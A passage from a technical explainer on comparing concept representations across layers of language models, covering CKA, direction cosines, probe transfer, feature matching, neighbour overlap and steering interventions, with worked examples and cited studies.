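| Score rises without better interchangeability | Bogdanov and Huang, added training loss | Two autoencoders at one layer | Constructed |
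| Similar inputs and architecture | Usama and Chang; Davari and colleagues, early layers | Different models | Natural |
| Some inputs move far away | Davari and colleagues, shifted classes and images | A layer and an altered copy | Constructed |
| Irrelevant activity lowers the score | Qian and Pehlevan | Different networks | Theoretical construction |
| Training targets the score, outputs held fixed | Davari and colleagues, rewritten similarities | Layers of one model | Constructed |
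| Weights change, outputs held fixed | Huang and colleagues | A network before and after | Constructed |

The proofs and constructed examples show that a layer score and a concept measurement can disagree in both directions, but they don't estimate how often this happens between neighbouring layers of an ordinary language model. The studies that track features across layers come closest, but none of them reports CKA for the same layers and inputs. They also track features learned by an autoencoder rather than labelled concepts such as truth or deception, and their results range from widespread feature turnover to features that persist over several layers.

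There is even less evidence of low scores where concepts stay intact. Massive activations could cause this within one model, since they can lower CKA where they first appear. But Gahtan and colleagues did not test whether a particular concept remained readable across such a layer.

There is some reason to expect that a single layer rarely removes a concept completely, since a concept stays in the residual stream unless a layer's update happens to cancel it. Weakening a concept or mixing it with others requires less precise cancellation, which fits the evidence that many features change without vanishing. Partial change between neighbouring layers is therefore probably common, at least in GPT-2 small, but we don't know how often a labelled concept disappears between two layers with a high similarity score.

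## What should be measured when one concept matters?

Anyone who depends on one concept can measure it directly at both layers, often with only a few hundred labelled inputs. The right measurement depends on the purpose. Reusing a steering vector at another layer requires the concept's direction to be roughly the same there, while training a new detector at that layer only requires the concept to be readable. Neither measurement shows whether the model uses the concept.

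### The angle between the two directions

The simplest measurement is the cosine between the concept's difference-in-means directions at the two layers. A value near 1 means the direction from the earlier layer still points along the concept in the later one. A lower value can mean that the direction has changed or that the estimates are noisy, so interpreting it requires knowing what cosine the same noise would produce if the direction had not changed.

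To find out, split the labelled inputs in half and estimate the direction from each half. Let $a_1$ be the cosine between the two estimates at the earlier layer and $a_2$ the same quantity at the later layer. If the true cosine between the layers is $c$, then taking the earlier direction from one half and the later direction from the other gives about

$$c_{\text{observed}} \approx c\,\sqrt{a_1 a_2}.$$

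Using the same half for both layers would make the directions look too similar, because the residual stream carries much of the sampling error forward. Henry found an agreement of 0.97 in seven models, but in Gemma-2-2B it was only 0.76. If both layers of that model were equally noisy, a direction that was identical in both would have an observed cosine of 0.76, and an observed cosine of 0.6 would mean a true cosine of 0.79.

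The cosine also needs a chance level. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Differences between group means are less random than that, because they tend to lie along a layer's strongest components. If $u$ and $v$ are the differences that two unrelated labellings produce in layers with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(u^\top v)^2]}{\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert v\rVert^2} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2} = \frac{1}{R}.$$

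The typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{R}$, or 0.2 when the participation ratio $R$ is 25. Shuffling the labels measures this level directly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which transfers concept directions between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, uses a shuffled baseline of this kind.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tracked one concept, preference between tasks, across the layers of Gemma-3-27B. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks, inferred from its choices how strongly it preferred each task, and trained a probe at each of 20 layers to predict that preference. Between layers 29 and 59, the probes' weight vectors had cosines of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between adjacent sampled layers. The weight vectors from layers 2 to 17 were nearly perpendicular to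 these. The probe at layer 2 already predicted preferences with a correlation of about 0.6, so the information was readable early on, but along a different direction.

A high cosine doesn't show that the concept is as strong or as cleanly separated as before, as the first section's four-statement example showed.

A low cosine between two concept directions can also come from a poor estimate of one of them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports that Gemma's own difference-in-means direction for sentiment has an AUROC of only 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a random positive input scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A sentiment direction transferred from another model pointed away from Gemma's own but still steered sentiment the right way, probably because most of Gemma's own direction had little to do with sentiment.

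### Moving a probe to the next layer

A more direct test for a detector is to apply the earlier layer's probe to the later layer's activations and count its mistakes. If it does well, the detector can be reused. If not, the next step is to train a new probe at the later layer. If the new probe succeeds, the concept is present in a form the old probe can't detect. If it also fails, the concept is probably no longer linearly readable, at least with that much training data.

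A probe can still work after the concept direction rotates a lot, because its output depends only on the activation's component along the probe's weights. Suppose the two classes differ by a vector parallel to the weights, and the next layer adds a perpendicular vector of the same length to that difference. The concept direction rotates 45 degrees, but the gap between the classes in the probe's output stays the same.

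*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes transfer from a base model to successors trained on a stronger model's outputs. It applied the base model's safety probe unchanged at the same layer of each successor and compared its results with those of a probe trained on that successor. It also divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before measuring the angle between their concept directions. Rescaling coordinates changes cosines, so the two layers need the same scaling.

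A probe's threshold can be wrong even when its weights still separate the classes. If a layer adds the same vector to every activation, all the probe's outputs shift by a constant, and inputs that were just below the threshold may now be above it. This shift doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on how the outputs are ranked. A probe with 50 per cent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.95 therefore needs a new threshold rather than new weights.

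In the preference experiment, how well probes transferred between layers tracked the cosine similarities. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe trained on any layer after about the 26th also predicted preferences well at the other layers in that range, but probes transferred poorly between early and late layers.

If the unchanged probe fails and a new one succeeds, a map between the layers can show whether the concept moved along with everything else. Run ordinary text through the model, without concept labels, and find the matrix $B$ that best predicts the earlier layer's activations from the later layer's, $YB \approx X$. The old probe then becomes

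$$w' = Bw,$$

because $Yw' = YBw \approx Xw$. If $w'$ works, the concept has moved in the way that ordinary activations did, as in the rotation Oskin fitted.

There are good results for this kind of transfer between models, where the problem is harder. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct have the same number of layers and coordinates, so one can apply a probe from either to the other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) did this at layer 25 on trivia questions:

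| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on the same model | 96.6 |
| Applied unchanged to the other model | 48.0 |
| Applied to the other model through 300 anchors | 94.0 |

The last row describes each activation by its similarity to the activations of 300 fixed inputs, the anchors. Rotating a model's activations leaves those similarities unchanged, so the probe doesn't depend on either model's coordinates. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) instead used a fitted map between models. With that map, a probe trained on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters was about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter version as one trained on the larger model.

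A fitted map can make two layers look more alike than they are, especially if it was fitted using labels. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, discuss an earlier finding that a map trained to give correct answers can join image classifiers even when they rely on different visual cues. To expose the difference, they optimise random noise until the first network represents it almost exactly like a real image, then train the map on such inputs. If the second network relies on cues that the first ignores, the joined network then agrees less with the second network.

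For a single concept, the map should be fitted to activations rather than concept labels, because a map trained on labels is itself a new probe. But if the concept hardly varies in the text used for fitting, the data don't determine how the map acts along the concept's direction. The transferred probe may then fail even if that direction changed in the same way as the rest of the representation.

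### Agreement on the concept's own labels

Two probes can be equally accurate and still make mistakes on different inputs. To compare their outputs, take the concept's centred labels $z$ and the readout matrices $K_X$ and $K_Y$ behind the readout theorem, and compute

$$A(z) = \frac{z^\top K_X K_Y z}{\lVert K_X z\rVert\,\lVert K_Y z\rVert}.$$

This is the correlation between the two layers' readouts of one chosen concept. For truth in the four statements it is 0.6.

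A value near 1 means both layers rank the inputs almost identically. A low value means at least one readout has lost the concept or mixed it with something else. The probes' accuracy alone doesn't determine how closely their readouts agree. Suppose two probes are each right on 90 per cent of a balanced set. Their yes-or-no outputs correlate at 1 if they make the same mistakes, at 0.64 if their mistakes are independent within each class, and at 0.6 if they never err on the same input. Shared mistakes suggest, but don't prove, that both probes use the same information.

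The measured similarity depends on the choice of readout. In the earlier example of truth and politeness squeezed together, the difference-in-means readouts of the two layers correlate at only 0.71, although unpenalised probes agree perfectly. A gap like this indicates that the concepts have become entangled, not that information about truth has been lost.

High agreement can also be spurious. If another feature correlates with the labels and dominates both readouts, their agreement will reflect that feature rather than the concept. If each layer has as many independent coordinates as there are inputs, unpenalised probes can fit any labels perfectly, so their agreement on those inputs is always 1. One should therefore fit the readouts on one set of inputs and compare their outputs on another, preferably within each class as well as over the whole set. Like CKA, the measure is unaffected by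 a shared rotation.

### CKA on inputs that differ in the concept

CKA is more informative about a concept when little else varies. One way to do this is to build pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, then subtract each pair's mean activation from both activations in the pair.

Pair "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Peru", and the two statements about nine and two with each other. Subtracting the pair averages removes topic. What remains of the second coordinate, in the order of the table in the first section, is (1, 1, −1, −1) in the earlier layer and (1.4, −0.2, −1.4, 0.2) in the later one. With one coordinate left, CKA is the squared correlation:

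$$\left(\frac{2.4}{\sqrt{4\cdot 4}}\right)^2 = 0.36.$$

On the full activations it was 0.992. The score has fallen because truth now accounts for all of the variance instead of a tenth.

A high restricted score means that the layers arrange these inputs similarly once the shared content is removed. Whether that arrangement reflects the concept depends on the pairs. If every true statement is longer than its false partner, the subtraction doesn't remove the length difference, which may dominate the result. The score still ignores rotations. Restricting the sample also leaves fewer rows, so the debiased estimator matters more.

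Alternatively, one can keep all the inputs and project each layer onto a subspace associated with the concept. If each subspace is a single direction, CKA is the squared correlation between the two readouts. A larger subspace can capture a concept with several parts, but the strongest part again dominates the score, and choosing the subspace from the same labels can inflate the score.

### Matching features one by one

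Matching sparse-autoencoder features between layers, as in the studies described earlier, can find changes that nobody thought to label. A close match means something similar is present in both layers, but the absence of one is harder to interpret because the second autoencoder may have divided the same information differently.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tested whether matched features mean the same thing by comparing automatically written explanations of features at layers 5 and 6 of a language model. Explanations of the most strongly matched pairs had an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.16 for the weakest matches. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. Most of the strong matches were features for single names such as "Cruz" or "Scott", so these results are weaker evidence that matched features for an abstract concept such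 as deception share a meaning.

The matching method affects what can be found. Balagansky and colleagues found that matching worked best at an intermediate level of sparsity and became harder when more than 100 features were active at once. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* describes an alternative to one-to-one pairing, which multiplies one autoencoder's output weights by the next one's input weights. The result is a table of links between all pairs of features, which can show a feature splitting or merging.

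Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, developed a version for image classifiers that doesn't require a matching feature. They factor one network's activation matrix as

$$A_1 \approx U_1 W_1,$$

where each row of $W_1$ is a concept vector and each column of $U_1$ records how strongly that concept appears in each image patch. They then train a sparse linear regression to predict each column of $U_1$ from the other network's activations. The score for a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual values. This is close to the readout agreement above, with an extracted concept in place of labels.

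To check the method, they trained two networks to classify birds from photographs, some of which had a pink square added. In the first network's training images, the square appeared on 70 per cent of the photographs of one species, the common eider, so it helped identify that species. In the second network's, it appeared on half of the photographs of every species, so it carried no information about species. Both networks were about 34 per cent accurate on the test set. The second network's activations predicted the first network's pink-square concept with a correlation of about zero, but two other concepts in the first network were still highly predictable.

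A low correlation might only reflect errors on patches that don't matter to the classifier's output. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore replaced a concept's values with the predicted ones, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the classifier. Replacing less predictable concepts changed the activations more, but it changed the output only if the original network had relied on those concepts. All these comparisons were between networks, but the regression could also be used on neighbouring layers.

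Some studies match features individually and then summarise the matches with a layer score. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired features from two language models by the correlation of their activations, then ran SVCCA on the paired features' weight vectors. A set of pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 could have an SVCCA score of 0.03. Filtering typically kept about a fifth of the pairs, so the scores left out most features.

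*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore et al., 2025) used the same method on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The best SVCCA score was 0.73, while the best score from representational similarity analysis, which compares distances between features, was 0.22. Before filtering, the average activation correlation was highest for a different pair of layers. A single score for thousands of feature matches doesn't show which matches failed, just as a CKA score doesn't show which directions failed to match.

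Restricting the similarity score to features about one subject helps somewhat. Lan and colleagues compared layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M and found an SVCCA score of 0.83 for 24 features about emotions, against 0.15 when they shuffled the pairs. For 228 features about time, the scores were 0.59 and 0.05. The shuffled score is higher for the smaller group, so scores for different subjects aren't directly comparable. For a single feature, it is better to measure how well that feature matches its counterpart in the other model.

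### Neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap compares which inputs lie close together. For each of $n$ inputs, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in each layer, $N_k^X(i)$ and $N_k^Y(i)$, and calculate the average share that they have in common:

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lvert N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\right\rvert.$$

The overlap is 1 if every input keeps the same $k$ nearest neighbours and about $k/(n-1)$ if the layers are unrelated. A high value shows that similar inputs stay similar, even if distances between dissimilar ones have changed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that stretching all distances nonlinearly can lower CKA while leaving every neighbour set intact. Overlap is therefore less affected than CKA when a few inputs move far away.

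Neighbour overlap also depends on how many inputs one uses. With $k=10$, the neighbours are the closest 10 per cent of 100 inputs but the closest 0.1 per cent of 10,000. Shi and colleagues show that overlap can therefore fall as the sample grows, even when the models haven't changed, because the comparison is made at finer distances. For several pairs of models, overlap stayed nearly stable when they increased $k$ in proportion to the sample size.

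Neighbour overlap looks only at nearby inputs, but it doesn't isolate a concept, because the features that vary most still decide which inputs are close. In the four-statement example, each statement's nearest neighbour in both layers is the one on the same topic with the opposite truth value. Overlap with $k=1$ is therefore 1, although no straight line separates true from false in the later layer. The share of neighbours with the same label is more relevant to the concept, but it also depends on the stronger features. In this example it is zero in both layers, even though a probe works perfectly in the earlier one.

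### Adding and removing the direction

Only an intervention can show whether a model uses a concept. Adding the concept vector at a layer tests whether the direction can influence behaviour there, and removing it tests whether later computation depends on it. Comparing layers requires making changes of the same size relative to the activations, measuring the same outcome and using the same control directions.

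Gilg and colleagues added their preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. At layer 23, with a vector 6 per cent as long as the average activation, Gemma chose the first task with a probability of about 0.99. Reversing the sign lowered this probability to 0.01, and a random vector of the same length had no effect.

They then repeated the test across the network, using each layer's own probe. Steering worked mainly at layers 17 to 26 and its effect dropped sharply beyond layer 35, while preferences were easiest to read at layer 32. So a direction can remain stable and easy to read after it has lost most of its influence on the choice.

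In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences slightly better than Gemma's did at its steering layer (a correlation of 0.946 against 0.874), but steering shifted choices only about a fifteenth as much. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks and six layers. It used one steering method on a model that routes each token through only some of its parts, so the representation may still matter in ways this intervention didn't detect.

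One can remove a direction $u$ by subtracting each activation's component along it, $h' = h - (h^\top u)u$. Henry did this for 17 concepts in 29 models and measured how well the final layer still separated inputs with and without the concept. Separation fell by an average of 66.3 per cent, compared with 0.07 per cent for random directions. Random directions are a weak control, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction contains almost none of the signal. A high-variance direction or another concept's direction would be a stronger control.

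Removing a concept also tends to have a larger effect at later layers, because the network has fewer layers left in which to rebuild it. A larger effect at layer 30 than at layer 20 therefore doesn't by itself show that the model relies more on the concept at layer 30.

If removing a direction has little effect, the model may have other copies of the information. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from layer 32 and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted preferences almost as well on similar tasks, but its performance collapsed on topics absent from its training data. The remaining directions seem to have encoded topics that correlated with preference, so testing only on familiar topics would have made the original direction look unnecessary.

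### Does one layer's vector produce the next one's?

A cosine compares the two layers' vectors as they stand. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, instead pass the first vector through the network. Let $f$ be the computation that turns an activation $a$ at the earlier layer into the activation at the later one. They define concept vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ as consistent if, for every input,

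$$f(a+v_1) = f(a)+v_2,$$

and measure the consistency error $\lVert f(a+v_1)-(f(a)+v_2)\rVert$. In the experiments, both vectors are about 1 per cent as long as the average activation in their layer. An error of zero means that the two interventions have the same effect on everything that follows.

Unlike the cosine, this test allows for rotation. If the layer multiplies every activation by a matrix $M$, then $v_2 = Mv_1$ is consistent with $v_1$ however far $M$ turns it. For a differentiable $f$, Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistency on all possible activations requires

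$$f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b,$$

where $g$ repeats each time one moves by $v_1$. A trained nonlinear layer is unlikely to have this form. For instance, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, passes on an added value for some inputs and blocks it for others.

Some error is therefore expected, so comparing it with the error for other vectors is more informative than checking whether it is zero. Nicolson and colleagues tested concepts such as "striped" in the image classifier ResNet-50, and simple shapes, colours and textures in a smaller network trained on synthetic images. For "striped", the ordinary concept vectors gave a smaller error than random vectors, so the two layers' vectors were related. Adjusting $v_2$ by gradient descent reduced the error further, but not to zero.

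The gap between the ordinary and adjusted vectors may arise because different layers represent different components of a concept. It may also arise because the ordinary vectors are classifier weights, which need not point along the concept direction.

A concept vector's effect on the final answer can reverse from one layer to the next. For each layer, Nicolson and colleagues calculated the share of a class's images whose class score rises with a small step along the concept vector. In the synthetic dataset, the "cross" vector had a positive influence on one class at one layer and a negative one at the next, although classifiers for shapes were over 93 per cent accurate at both.

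To see how common this was, they scored each combination of concept and class from 0, when the layers split evenly between positive and negative influence, to 1, when the influence had the same sign in every layer. The average was 0.841 on the synthetic images and 0.868 for ResNet-50. The layers split evenly in 5.5 and 2.1 per cent of cases respectively, and the score was 0.5 or lower in 23 and 14 per cent. The sign was usually the same across layers, but testing only one layer would have been misleading in a fair number of cases.

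### An illustrative diagnosis

In an invented example that shows how the measurements fit together, a truth probe is 90 per cent accurate at one layer. Between that layer and the next, CKA is 0.99 and the cosine between the truth directions is 0.4. The original probe performs at chance in the later layer, but a probe refitted there is 90 per cent accurate on new statements. The classes are balanced, the participation ratio is 25, and truth directions estimated from separate halves of the data have a cosine of 0.97 in both layers.

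| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CKA of 0.99 | Complete loss of any concept with more than 2.8% of the variance | Any shared rotation, or the loss of a weaker concept |
| Cosine of 0.4 | A truth direction that has stayed in place | Whether truth turned alone or with everything else |
| Old probe at chance | Reusing the detector as it is | Whether its weights or its threshold failed |
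| Refitted probe at 90% | Loss of linearly readable information about truth | Whether the model uses that information |

The CKA limit comes from the bound derived earlier and holds only for the inputs used to compute the score.

The old probe does worse than the cosine would suggest. If the noise were equal in all directions and the old weights pointed along the old truth direction, a probe that was 90 per cent accurate would still be about 70 per cent accurate, with an AUROC of 0.77, after the truth direction turned to a cosine of 0.4 with the old one. If the measured AUROC is near 0.77, the old weights still carry some signal and the threshold has moved. If it is near 0.5, a strong unrelated feature may now lie along the old weights, or the weights may have been far from the difference in means from the start.

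The next step is to fit a map between the layers on ordinary text and use it to transfer the old probe to the other layer. If accuracy returns to about 90 per cent, the truth direction has moved with the rest of the activations, and CKA was high because it is unaffected by such a move. The Llama and Mistral probes behaved much like this. If the transferred probe fails, the text used to fit the map may contain too little variation in truth, or attention may have added the information from other tokens.

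For a monitor, the refitted probe is a sufficient test. A steering vector needs another test, which compares the effect of adding each layer's own vector at that layer with the effect of adding the earlier layer's vector at the later layer.

### Matching layers across networks

All these measurements except neighbour overlap require someone to choose or extract a concept first. A layer score is better for questions about whole layers, such as which layers of two networks correspond. A single concept is a poor guide for matching layers because it can be readable in almost all of them, as Gemma's preferences were from layer 2 to layer 59. CKA passed the layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues designed.

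Scores based on paired features give plausible matches between language models too. Lan and colleagues found that layers 2 and 3 of the six-layer Pythia-70M were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the twelve-layer Pythia-160M. Son and colleagues compared two Gemma models and found that layer 14 of 26 in one best matched layer 19 of 42 in the other.

Picking the highest score from a large table of layer pairs introduces bias, because some pairs score well by chance. Shi and colleagues show that the highest score expected by chance rises with the layers' effective dimension, so it can differ between models. Researchers can estimate it by shuffling the inputs of one network, finding the maximum again, and repeating this many times. A pair of layers that stands out from the shuffled results is a sensible first choice for moving a probe from one model to another, and labelled examples can then show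 whether the probe works there.
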